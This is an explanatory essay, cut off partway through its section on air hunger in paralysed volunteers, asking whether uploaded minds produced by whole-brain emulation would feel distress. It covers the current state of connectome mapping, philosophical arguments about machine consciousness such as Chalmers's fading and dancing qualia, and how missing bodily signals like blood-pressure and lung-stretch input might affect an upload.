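# Would Uploaded Minds Suffer? Distress and Personal Identity after Whole-Brain Emulation

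## What whole-brain emulation is and where it stands

Whole-brain emulation, informally called mind uploading, is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain on a computer. Engineers would record the brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the record, and run the model, which should go on thinking, remembering and reacting much as the person did. The resulting person is called an upload, and the biological person whose brain was recorded is called the original. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and even the models of worms and flies leave out a lot.

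Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the causal steps inside the system at some chosen level of description. In symbols, treat the brain as a state x that changes under a rule f, given an input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with output O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the brain only if its own updating rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so small errors grow and no copy would match its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict target, a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's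 own noise. Such a copy would still diverge from the original, but only in ways the original might have changed anyway.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent something, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, the model can produce sentences expressing grief because the diary contained some, even though nothing inside the model resembles the grieving brain.

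### From brain to running model

Ideally, researchers first record the brain's activity while the person is alive, because the recordings show how the neurons behave and give the finished model something to match. Technicians then preserve the tissue with chemicals, embed it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.

Tracing turns the photographs into a wiring map, or connectome. Software follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, such as fusing two neurons into one or cutting a fibre short. Rare errors do a lot of damage because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, a one-millimetre fibre runs through 50,000 images at a resolution of 20 nanometres.

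The next step, assigning properties to the neurons and synapses (the contacts between neurons), relies on guesswork. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that a connectome records which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. It does not record how strong the signal is at each synapse, how the synapse changes with learning, or what happens when a modulating chemical spreads through the brain. In a 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain, each neuron accumulates current, fires at a threshold and resets. The number of synapses between two cells sets the weight of their connection, and every neuron gets the same threshold and time constants, since nobody can measure them cell by cell. The modellers fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. Even so, according to Zanichelli and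 colleagues, the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. That is impressive, but the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which use well-studied circuits, and the model left out most chemical modulation. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a human emulation built this way would preserve the person's moods.

Finally the computer runs the model, updating every neuron moment by moment, and engineers connect it to a simulated or robotic body and its surroundings. This setup has to turn the model's motor signals into movement and speech, and supply light, sound, touch and the hormones that a biological body would have sent. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain connected to a virtual body. A human upload would also need synapses that keep changing to form lasting memories.

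### What has to be true for it to work

The procedure rests on assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom list so that experiments could refute them. One is physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts. They call it convenient but not strictly necessary, because some non-physicalist theories also allow minds to appear in emulations. They add that an upload can have felt experience (what it is like to be in a state such as pain) only if the same mental state can occur in different materials. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on how a system's parts interact, accept that this is possible, while others deny it.

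The brain's activity must also be computable, though Sandberg and Bostrom allow for an uncomputable part if it makes no difference to behaviour. This is enough for their purposes, but it leaves open whether an emulation would feel distress, since something that doesn't affect behaviour might still matter to feeling.

How much detail an emulation would need is also unsettled. Sandberg and Bostrom assume "scale separation", meaning that at some scale the finer processes stop affecting the larger ones. Computers have this property, since a program's logic does not depend on the exact currents in the chips, but turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large swirls requires modeling the small ones. If the brain has no such scale, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, participants put the necessary detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model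 that also tracks chemical concentrations inside the cells, though two suspected that the first emulations would also need the states of protein complexes. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the MIT doctoral student Jeffrey Brown says the field has no consensus on what "good enough" means.

Two other assumptions on the 2008 list bear on distress. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body, and that builders need to know the brain's components and local rules but need not understand the whole. As they acknowledge, a team could therefore complete an emulation without learning how the brain produces consciousness. The team might then have no idea whether the upload felt anything.

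Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria start with a parts list and a complete scan, followed by an emulation whose activity resembles one particular brain more than any other. Above these are an upload that can fill the person's social role, one that has the same kind of felt experience as the original, and one that counts as the original's continuation. Sandberg and Bostrom did not examine these top three criteria because they considered them too poorly understood, and the 2025 report also excludes consciousness and the preservation of personality. The engineering literature therefore does not address whether an upload would feel distress.

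### Destructive scanning and the alternatives

Slicing a brain to scan it destroys it, so the original does not live on beside the upload. Every existing method of mapping synapses across a whole brain is destructive.

Non-destructive scanning would leave the original person alive, so two people would remember the same childhood. Sandberg and Bostrom thought its prospects were poor. One scheme they discuss would place a trillion tiny machines on or inside the neurons and carry the data out through a network of optical fibres. The fibres alone would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the volume of blood normally in the brain, and might obstruct blood flow if they ran through the vessels.

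Gradual replacement would swap the brain's tissue piece by piece for artificial parts that interact with the remaining tissue in the same way, until only the artificial system is left. It is appealing because there is no obvious moment when the person stops existing. The philosopher John Searle has argued that consciousness could still fade out along the way. Gradual replacement would also be difficult in practice, because the equipment would have to read a living, changing organ and connect to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Anyone who could build such equipment could already scan a brain by taking it apart, so Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect gradual replacement to come first.

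### How far the field has got

Complete maps exist only for small animals. The table follows Zanichelli and colleagues' September 2025 account, updated for the male fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the male fly map in September 2026 as the largest yet. The map covers 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took ten years, according to the Russian news report *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026).

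| Animal | Neurons | Synapse-level map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete, in about ten versions |
| Fruit fly, adult | About 140,000 (female brain); over 166,000 (male brain and nerve cord) | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | Roughly 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
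| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

Estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain differ widely. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, cites a 2023 study by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, which estimated $200–300 million for imaging, another $7–21 billion for human correction of the tracing, and up to 17 years for the whole project. The essay argues for about $100 million and five years, based on swelling the tissue so that light microscopes can image it, using protein "barcodes" to give each neuron its own colour, and improving the tracing software. Correction accounts for most of the older estimate, so a method that removed most of that work would change the total substantially. But the barcoding demonstration covered only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of a brain larger than 400 cubic millimetres,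 and the McGovern Institute's article still puts the mouse map 10 to 15 years away. The $100 million figure looks like the cost if every new method scales up well.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging alone would occupy some 30,000 electron microscopes for a decade for a human brain at current speeds. The data would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a couple of thousand times as much as for a mouse brain. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) notes that swelling the tissue improves resolution in proportion to the expansion, but volume grows with its cube, so tissue enlarged twentyfold in each direction has 8,000 times the volume to image. The paper proposes X-rays as a faster method, but so far they show cell bodies and not the fibres between them.

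Computing power is a smaller obstacle to whole-brain emulation than measurement. Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that handles 100 trillion synapses. Neither simulation is an upload of a person. The Fudan team extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and Asimov Press estimates that the model had five to ten times too few synapses per neuron. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, identifies measurement as the main barrier because nobody can observe one living brain closely enough to know what should go into the model.

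Brain activity is the hardest thing to measure. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved, even in the worm. In people, surgeons can record perhaps a hundred neurons with one probe for ten or twenty minutes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that full human recordings will never be possible. Modellers would therefore have to infer how a human brain behaves from its structure, which they cannot yet do reliably for any animal. Davy Deng, another doctoral student in the McGovern Institute's article, uses the worm to argue that wiring alone is not enough. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues agree, though they rate the worm models more highly because the models reproduce some behaviours.

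Forecasts vary accordingly. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a model built on a primate's connectome ten years away and a functional "digital twin" of the human brain twenty years away, while Asimov Press expects a human emulation within a few decades. Some nearer-term projects use similar terms for something other than emulation. Stanford researchers plan to train a digital twin of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). By the 2008 definition, a model that learns to match recordings is a simulation rather than an emulation, unless its inner workings also match the brain's.

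### What distress is, and what it depends on

Distress is an unpleasant experience. It can be bodily, like the feeling of being unable to breathe, or reflective, like dread at the thought of deletion.

Pain and distress overlap, but either can occur without the other. Air hunger or dread can distress someone who is in no pain, and a person who enjoys the burn of a hot chilli is in mild pain but not distressed. Switching off an upload's pain pathways would therefore not guarantee its comfort.

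Distress is also different from behaviour that looks like it. An accurate emulation would plead or weep whenever the original would have, so its pleading is stronger evidence that the copy is accurate than that it is suffering. An upload could also suffer without showing any sign of it if its operator (whoever controls the hardware and software it runs on) had disconnected its speech.

A life can also go badly without distress. If an operator lies to an upload about what happened to its family, and the upload lives on contentedly, we might reasonably think the lie makes its life worse. A person in mourning is distressed, but her life may otherwise be going well.

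An upload can be distressed only if it can feel, whatever its behavior suggests. If it can feel, several possible causes of distress come from the emulation procedure. The simulated body and surroundings determine what signals the upload receives, and a brain used to sensing a heartbeat and breathing may react badly to their absence. Assigning properties to neurons involves guesswork, which affects the copy's accuracy, and some errors might produce a disturbed mind from a healthy original. Other causes would remain even if the engineering were perfect. An upload may know or suspect that it is a copy, and what it believes about that could frighten it. It also depends on an operator who can pause it, alter it or run it again. A person considering destructive scanning also faces the question of whether the life that begins on the computer would be their own or somebody else's.

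## Whether an uploaded mind would feel anything

Functionalists don't think it matters what a mind's parts are made of, so they expect a good enough emulation to have feelings. If they are right, an upload of someone in agony would be in agony too. Their opponents think that the brain's material, or the way its parts physically affect one another, contributes something that a program leaves out. If the opponents are right, an upload might weep without feeling anything, or feel something different from what the original person would have felt.

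The philosopher David Chalmers gave functionalists their best-known arguments in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurt of a headache.) He defends a principle of organizational invariance, which states that if a system has experiences, any system with the same functional organization has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of a functional organization lists the system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the other components and on the inputs. It must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers expects a description at the level of neurons to suffice. He grants that we can coherently imagine an unfeeling duplicate of a person, but claims that such a duplicate is impossible under the laws of nature.

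### Fading qualia

The fading qualia argument starts from a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip receives the electrical and chemical signals that its neuron received and sends out whatever the neuron would have sent. As the silicon region grows, the chips inside it exchange digital signals directly, and only those at its edge still convert between digital and chemical signals.

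1. Suppose that the all-silicon brain at the end feels nothing.
2. Every chip does its neuron's job, so the patient's behaviour and judgements stay the same throughout.
3. Experience must therefore either vanish at a single swap or fade over many.
4. It doesn't vanish at a single swap, because a law of nature under which one neuron could switch off a whole mind would be unlike any known law.
5. It doesn't fade either, because a half-replaced patient would then be a rational, conscious person who was wrong about nearly everything they felt.
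6. So the supposition is false, and the silicon brain is conscious.

Chalmers imagines the half-replaced patient, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe sees faded pink where the original person would see bright red uniforms, and feels only the mildest twinge instead of a throbbing headache. Yet he complains about the headache just as the original would, and believes what he says. When experience fades in ordinary cases, such as falling asleep, people also lose the ability to respond and discriminate, but Joe can still tell apart every shade that he supposedly no longer sees.

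John Searle imagined a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced by chips. She realises that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. If that could happen, replacement might leave a person terrified and unable to say so. Chalmers replies that no physical process is available to produce her terror, since the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and the chips do exactly what the lost neurons did. This seems right unless thoughts can occur independently of the brain, so Searle's scenario is a poor reason to fear an accurate replacement.

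### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't show that the silicon brain has the same experiences as the original. It might see blue where the original saw red, and call it "red" without being wrong about how vivid or varied its colours are. Chalmers has a second argument for this case.

Suppose the silicon brain sees blue where the original saw red, and surgeons replace the original 10% at a time. Red and blue are so different that the patient's experience must differ clearly between at least two neighbouring stages, though only a tenth of the brain separates them. The surgeons build that tenth in silicon, install it beside the matching neurons, and add a switch that determines which circuit drives the rest of the brain. Each flip changes the patient's experience of an apple from red to blue or back again. The patient is staring at the apple but notices nothing, because the rest of the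 brain receives the same signals either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's situation.

The argument also counts against the view that silicon would feel nothing. If that view were right, a switch of this kind could dim and restore a migraine while the patient went on describing a steady pain. Chalmers adds that if such changes were possible, they might already be happening to everyone, since the molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons keep doing the same job. Someone who thinks experience depends on biology can fairly reply that neurons replace molecules with others of the same kind, while silicon would be a different material. But they would still need to explain which chemical differences matter and why. A proposal called Access Monitor Prevent would use the dancing qualia argument to infer what digital minds feel.

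Chalmers originally thought the dancing argument was the stronger of the two, but he has since changed his mind, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

### Testing the premises

Premise 2 requires a chip that can do everything a neuron does. Perhaps no such chip is possible, because a neuron's work depends on chemistry that silicon can't reproduce. As Chalmers points out, this would not refute the principle of organizational invariance, but there would be no silicon brain to apply it to. For uploading, it would mean that a faithful emulation was impossible, not that one would feel nothing.

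Premise 5 is more vulnerable. It relies on the observation that people who are thinking clearly can usually tell what they are feeling. People with Anton syndrome are an exception, since they are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works perfectly. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, because Joe's introspection is failing badly and counts as healthy only if we have already decided that health is a matter of functional organization.

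Healthy people also make mistakes about their own experience. They can miss a large change in a scene they are watching. They also disagree about whether they feel their feet in their shoes when they aren't thinking about them, so some of them are presumably wrong. These mistakes are much smaller than Joe's, but nobody knows the extent of such errors. Some researchers doubt that anyone can detect them, because experience is private and introspection is complicated. Mckilliam (2025) examines this worry.

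A more basic difficulty is that the set-up of both thought experiments guarantees that the patient won't notice anything. Whatever part of the brain forms judgements about experience gets the same signals from the chips as it got from the neurons. People who think the material matters should therefore expect the change to go unnoticed, so the patient's failure to notice is only weak evidence against their view. Their view still has an awkward consequence, which is that our certainty about our own pain would be reliable only as long as our brains stayed biological. Chalmers presents his arguments as a way of showing this consequence, and does not call them proofs.

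Mogensen disputes premise 3's claim that experience must either fade or suddenly disappear. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain, in the way that water is H₂O. The chips preserve the pattern, so it never changes into one that would be an experience of paler colours. But it becomes doubtful whether the pattern is still *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a bronze statue of someone else. Similarly, there might be no fact of the matter about whether the half-replaced patient is conscious, but he would never be clearly conscious and mistake pink for red.

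Mogensen also answers readers who insist on an exact point at which experience ends. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright until there is no longer a legible sentence. An experience could likewise keep its full content while the physical process carrying it degraded, and then stop. If so, the headache of a patient undergoing replacement would stay just as strong until it was no longer clear that there was one, and the finished silicon brain would feel nothing.

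This reply depends on two disputed assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to make sense of. Mogensen's best defence is that evolution went from single cells to people in tiny steps, which makes a sharp first moment of consciousness hard to believe in. The second is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because the whole is. Without holism, replacing only the visual neurons would leave a patient who could still hear and feel but was blind without noticing, and Chalmers's argument would apply again. So premise 3 isn't secure, but rejecting it requires both assumptions and a biological theory of consciousness that still needs to be defended.

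### The case for biology

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. On the higher-order theory, a state becomes conscious when the person in that state has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, a state becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. Both theories define consciousness by functions that software might be able to perform. The biological theory, which Mandelbaum associates with Block, attributes experience to the interaction between electrical and chemical signals in neural tissue, and holds that this tissue is essential.

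One argument for the biological theory comes from a classic experiment on vision. Participants briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four, and afterwards they can report only three or four of them. But if a cue picks out one row after the letters disappear, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve, and that experience therefore includes more than the mind can access. Other researchers dispute this inference. Even if it is correct, it shows only that being conscious isn't the same as being available for report. Some other functional process, such as feedback within the visual system, could still make participants conscious of the letters.

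Mandelbaum's stronger evidence concerns chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which a wiring map doesn't record. These neuromodulators can silence a whole circuit or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, and they act on every neuron and synapse in the roundworm. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering the wiring. An upload built from wiring alone might therefore lack much of what gives people their moods and motivation. Mandelbaum doubts that it would want anything, since wanting seems to involve feeling, and without wants it might do nothing.

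This is a good argument against wiring-only emulation, but it doesn't show that software can't feel, because a more detailed model could include the neuromodulators. Mandelbaum calls this fallback "subneural functionalism" and points out that it makes the engineering much harder, perhaps hopelessly so. On this view, an upload could still feel distress if anyone managed to build one. Mandelbaum considers the biological theory one of the few live options but doesn't claim that it is true.

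The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) summarises Block's more general argument that any computation in the brain needs something underneath to carry it out, and that at some depth this is no longer computation. Theories that describe only the computation neglect the possibility that consciousness depends on what carries it out. Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, asks whether anaesthetics and psychedelics alter experience by changing the brain's computation, or whether the chemistry itself is part of the experience. These drugs can't settle the question as long as they change both together. A convincing case would need a chemical difference that changed what people felt without changing the brain's processing, but then people couldn't report the difference.

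The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness may depend on features of living things beyond the chemistry of signalling, such as metabolism and self-maintenance. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that anyone who holds this view must say what metabolism contributes to experience. If another medium could make the same contribution, the difference in material wouldn't matter, and if none could, an upload would feel nothing. The demand is reasonable, but failing to meet it wouldn't make the biological view false, and nobody can yet explain in detail how any functional organization produces experience either.

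The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues more broadly against uploading in Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026). He thinks believers in uploading abstract rules from the continuous activity of a body and then mistake those rules for the mind. He compares neural replacement to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced until none of the originals remained. New planks work as well as old ones because a ship has cleanly separable parts with a well-defined shape and arrangement. It is far from obvious that neurons are like planks, and if they aren't, premise 2 is doubtful. Jaeger also objects that no experiment could test functionalism about the mind. The objection is serious, but it applies equally to the claim that only living bodies can feel, because a faithful emulation would behave the same way on either view.

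Theorists of embodiment, who think a mind needs a body, raise an objection that is easier to accommodate. Mandelbaum regards it as a small obstacle, since anyone able to copy a whole brain could presumably give the copy inputs, outputs and objects to interact with. That answers those who think a mind needs bodily interaction, but not those who think it needs living flesh. Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, argues that embodiment and uploading are incompatible. His main reason, that an abstract pattern can't identify one individual mind, bears more on whose mind the upload has than on whether it feels anything.

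### From silicon chips to a running program

Chalmers's patient ends up with a chip for every neuron, but an upload would more likely be a program on a conventional computer, whose processors update the numbers representing each simulated neuron in turn. To extend his argument to this case, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to each other, then having each person take over the work of several others and keep written records, until one person does everything. If the causal organization survives among the marks on paper, he argues, so does the experience, although it wouldn't be the worker's own.

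Under integrated information theory (IIT), an emulation that behaves exactly like a brain wouldn't necessarily feel anything. According to IIT, a system's consciousness depends on how its physical parts constrain one another's past and future states, beyond what the parts do separately. Running a program that describes those constraints isn't enough. Graham Findlay and colleagues, in a 2024 paper cited by Kanai and Ma, argue from IIT that a computer could simulate a network of on-off units perfectly without sharing the network's experience. Under the theory, the relevant parts are the computer's hardware elements, which don't influence each other in the way the simulated units do. A machine with a separate physical unit for every neuron, connected as the neurons are, might be conscious even if an ordinary computer running the same model isn't. If IIT is right, the same brain model could suffer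 on one machine and feel nothing on another, while giving the same answers on both.

Kanai and Ma want to keep functionalism but agree that matching outputs is not enough. They illustrate the point with a device that has two binary variables, x and y, and an input u. At each step the device updates by the rules

x(t+1) = y(t), y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t),

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. The output is x. If u stays at 0 and the device starts with x = 0 and y = 1, it outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A lookup table that stores the right output for every input history would do the same. So would an "unfolded" circuit that uses a fresh pair of parts for each step, up to some fixed number of steps. But now hold y at 0 from the start. The original device outputs nothing but zeros. The table has no part corresponding to y, so there is nothing to hold, and in the unfolded circuit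 one would have to hold a different part at every step.

Kanai and Ma require a conscious system's duplicate to respond as the original would if the corresponding internal parts were changed. The matched states must also have real effects inside the duplicate, so that an observer can't create the match just by how they label its states. A recording of brain activity fails this test, because changing one frame doesn't change the next. An emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense seems much more likely to pass. If an engineer raises the stored voltage of one simulated neuron, the neurons downstream should respond as they would have in the brain.

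A running emulation is a physical process as well as a description of one, and we can't tell which properties of the brain it shares just by calling it a simulation. This answers the common objection that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends on the kind of organization they define, any system with the same organization has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that consciousness does depend on that kind of organization. They don't claim that ordinary computers meet the condition for human-like consciousness.

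Kanai and Ma's dispute with integrated information theory (IIT) is about scale. IIT's "exclusion" postulate allows a system only one conscious scale, the one at which its parts are most integrated. Kanai and Ma think a system might support experience at several scales at once, including the scale of the simulated neurons. They also suggest that treating hardware elements as the basic units is a choice made by an outside observer. They admit that their framework, unlike IIT, doesn't yet have a rule for picking the scale. No experiment has settled which view is right, so it remains open whether an accurate brain model on a conventional computer would feel anything.

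### What an upload's testimony is worth

Asking an upload whether it feels anything would not settle the question, because we can already predict its answer. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, doubts that a functional copy of a brain must produce similar experience, or any, but calls this an empirical question that we could test by making an emulation and seeing what happens. But a faithful emulation would answer as the original person would have, because its builders have reproduced every step that led from the person's brain activity to their speech.

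A little probability makes the point precise. Let F mean that the upload feels distress and R that it reports distress. By Bayes' rule,

odds of F after the report = odds of F before × P(R | F) / P(R | not F).

A report of distress normally raises the odds that someone is in distress, because people in distress are much more likely to report it than people who aren't. But if we know that the emulation is faithful and that the original would have reported distress in this situation, the upload will almost certainly report distress whether or not it feels any. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1, so the report barely changes the odds. The same is true of a long, thoughtful essay by the upload on how vivid its pain is.

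The computer scientist Marvin Minsky asked why we should think a simulation that claimed to be conscious was lying. If the sceptics are right, the claim would be false but not a lie, because it would come from the same mechanism that produces sincere claims in people, but without the feeling. Chalmers says that if surgeons fitted him with the dancing-qualia switch, he would report an unchanging red and become more convinced of functionalism. His opponents would predict the same report, so it shouldn't convince them.

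The upload couldn't check for itself whether its feelings had changed. It might try to compare today's headache with one it remembers from before the scan, but remembering a pain means re-creating something like the original brain state, and the upload would have to do that in its new medium. Özkural argues that it would therefore have no memory of how things used to feel, and would sincerely report that nothing had changed.

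Testimony becomes useful again once we have established by other means that emulations can feel. If functionalism is true, an upload's description of its distress is about as trustworthy as the original's would have been, and we can use it to learn whether the upload is in pain, frightened or short of breath. If an upload said it felt nothing, that would be evidence of a fault in the copy, because the original would presumably not have said so.

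### Feeling something different

An uploaded mind might also have something between full human experience and none. Özkural thinks a brain simulation would probably have experience, but with a different "texture", as a film keeps its pictures when transferred from 35mm to digital. He assumes that every physical system has some experience, and argues that different physical states must produce different experiences. Applied strictly, the second claim also implies that any two people's experiences differ, since no two human brains are in the same physical state. He therefore needs a reason to think that neurons and chips differ greatly in the respects that matter for feeling, and he concedes that nobody knows which respects those are.

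Even if the dancing argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out every change in experience. Chalmers admits that it can't exclude very small shifts, since changes that are each too slight to notice could add up to a noticeable one. He discusses shades of red, but by the same reasoning an upload's pain could be a little sharper or duller than the original's. The argument also doesn't strictly cover sensations outside the focus of attention, which might include a background ache. Nor does it cover changes in speed, because surgeons can't swap a slow circuit for a fast one and expect the brain to carry on as normal. This gap may matter in practice, since the Fudan simulation ran far slower than a brain. Chalmers replies that it would be arbitrary for speed to alter experience when no other change of hardware does.

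Nick Bostrom has suggested that replacing part of a brain could change the quantity of experience without changing its quality, just as two people with the same headache have more pain between them than one person does. An upload might then have less pain than its original even though the pain was no milder. Mogensen points out that this leaves open what happens when the last part of the brain is replaced. Either the quality survives in the finished silicon brain, which is then conscious, or it vanishes at that last step, a sudden disappearance that Bostrom was willing to rule out.

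An upload's pain might feel strange by human standards and still be awful, so for distress, a change in unpleasantness matters more than a change in other qualities of the pain. If an upload screamed and begged for a feeling to stop while the feeling was pleasant, the mismatch would be far bigger than seeing blue for red, because the upload would be enjoying what it judged unbearable and was trying to escape. The biological view doesn't strictly exclude this, but it gives no particular reason to expect it. If an accurate upload feels anything when it begs for relief, the safer guess is that the feeling is bad.

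## A brain cut off from the signals of a body

In an online forum post, a software engineer who had wanted for decades to be uploaded described a new fear. During a severe migraine, they had lost their sight, their hearing, the ability to move and most coherent thought. Afterwards they kept imagining an upload stuck in that condition, a brain running on a server with no eyes, ears, skin or muscles. Someone lying in a dark, silent tank can still feel their heart beating and their chest rising, but this upload couldn't. The engineer had learned to calm down by paying attention to their breathing, which the upload would be unable to do. It might spend decades with no clock and nothing to do, and it would experience even more time if the computer ran faster than a brain.

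The people who replied mostly thought this very unlikely. One said that a brain deprived of input soon produces its own, as it does in dreams, so the upload would hallucinate rather than experience nothing. Others couldn't see why anyone would run an upload without ever trying to talk to it. Another reader suggested that operators might have a legal duty to keep uploads running but not care how they felt, as happens to helpless residents in some care homes. So the scenario doesn't require malice. The link to the simulated body could fail without anybody checking, and an upload with no output couldn't complain. One reader took the fear for a symptom of trauma and urged the writer to get treatment, which was sensible advice but doesn't tell us what such an upload would feel.

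No human emulation exists to study, so any answer has to come from what is known about the nerves whose signals would be missing, and from people who have lost some sensation or movement.

### Why silence is not a neutral input

An upload whose senses are left unconnected may not be at peace, because many sensory nerves fire all the time, and a low firing rate carries information just as a high one does. Without a simulated body, an engineer still has to set a firing rate for every nerve that enters the brain. Zero is the obvious choice, but for some nerves it is the rate a dying body would produce.

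Take blood pressure. Nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and the neck's carotid arteries respond to stretch, so they fire faster as the pressure rises. In a simplified model, let P be the average pressure in millimetres of mercury, r the firing rate of one nerve ending, and P₀ the pressure below which it stops firing. Then

r = k(P − P₀) if P is above P₀, and r = 0 otherwise.

Suppose P₀ is 60 mmHg and k is 2 spikes per second per mmHg. A healthy pressure of 90 produces 60 spikes per second, and a serious loss of blood that lowers the pressure to 70 produces 20. The rate reaches zero only at 60 or below, where the organs may not get enough blood. These numbers are illustrative, and real nerve endings have different thresholds and respond to each pulse. But it is standard physiology that firing falls as pressure falls, so an input of zero would affect the brainstem in the same way as a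 collapse in blood pressure.

When the nerves that sense blood pressure fire less, the brainstem in a living body speeds up the heart and tightens the blood vessels, which raises the pressure until the nerves fire normally again. An upload's brainstem would send the same commands, but with no heart to respond, the input from those nerves would stay at zero. The emergency response would presumably continue indefinitely unless the brainstem adapted. This is an inference from how the circuit works, and no study of an emulation has tested it.

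Neck surgery or radiotherapy sometimes destroys the nerves from the carotid sensors, which leaves patients in a roughly similar position. They can have surges of very high blood pressure, a racing heart, headaches, sweating and anxiety. But some of their discomfort must come from the body's reaction, and an upload would have no pounding heart to feel. People also don't sense their blood pressure directly. The faintness of a real collapse in blood pressure comes from the brain running short of blood, which a model wouldn't reproduce unless somebody programmed it to. The upload might therefore be in a state of alarm without most of the usual sensations, and it is hard to say how unpleasant that would be.

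With breathing, the effect of a zero signal depends on which sensor it comes from. Physiologists use the term "air hunger" for the urge to breathe that builds up while you hold your breath. According to the review *Air Hunger* (2021), this urge increases with high carbon dioxide, low oxygen, exercise and blood acidity, and decreases when the lungs expand.

Oxygen is the reassuring case, because a brain that received no signals from the carotid bodies, small organs in the neck, would get nearly the same input from them as when oxygen is plentiful. These organs send more signals when oxygen is low. *Physiology of nitrogen* explains that breathing oxygen-rich gas nearly stops their nerve from firing and reduces or abolishes breathlessness.

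The lungs are the opposite case, since their stretch sensors fire only when they inflate. *Air Hunger* describes an experiment on paralysed cats in which a neuron in the midbrain was inactive while a ventilator inflated the lungs and became active when the ventilator paused. After the experimenters cut the vagus nerves, which carry the stretch signals, the neuron was active whether or not the ventilator was running. In another experiment, a volunteer held their breath for as long as possible, then took five breaths of a gas with too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide to improve the blood. The volunteer still felt much better and was able to hold their breath again. Expanding the lungs brings relief by itself, and an upload with no lung signals would never get that relief.

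Whether an upload would need relief from air hunger depends mostly on carbon dioxide. The sensors thought to control air hunger are in the brainstem, according to *Methods and Applications in Respiratory Physiology*, so a scan of the whole brain would include them. The model would have to supply their input, which is a chemical concentration. If the engineers set carbon dioxide to zero, the upload should have little urge to breathe and might not feel the lack of lungs. If they let the simulated tissue produce carbon dioxide without any blood flow to carry it away, the level would keep rising, and the upload might feel like someone who can never stop holding their breath. A team that knew this could keep the level low and add a rhythmic lung signal, which would be much easier than simulating lungs.

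### Air hunger in paralysed volunteers

Physiologists no longer think that breathlessness requires the breathing muscles to contract, so an upload with no muscles might still feel short of breath. They held the earlier view partly because completely paralysed people could tolerate long pauses in breathing.

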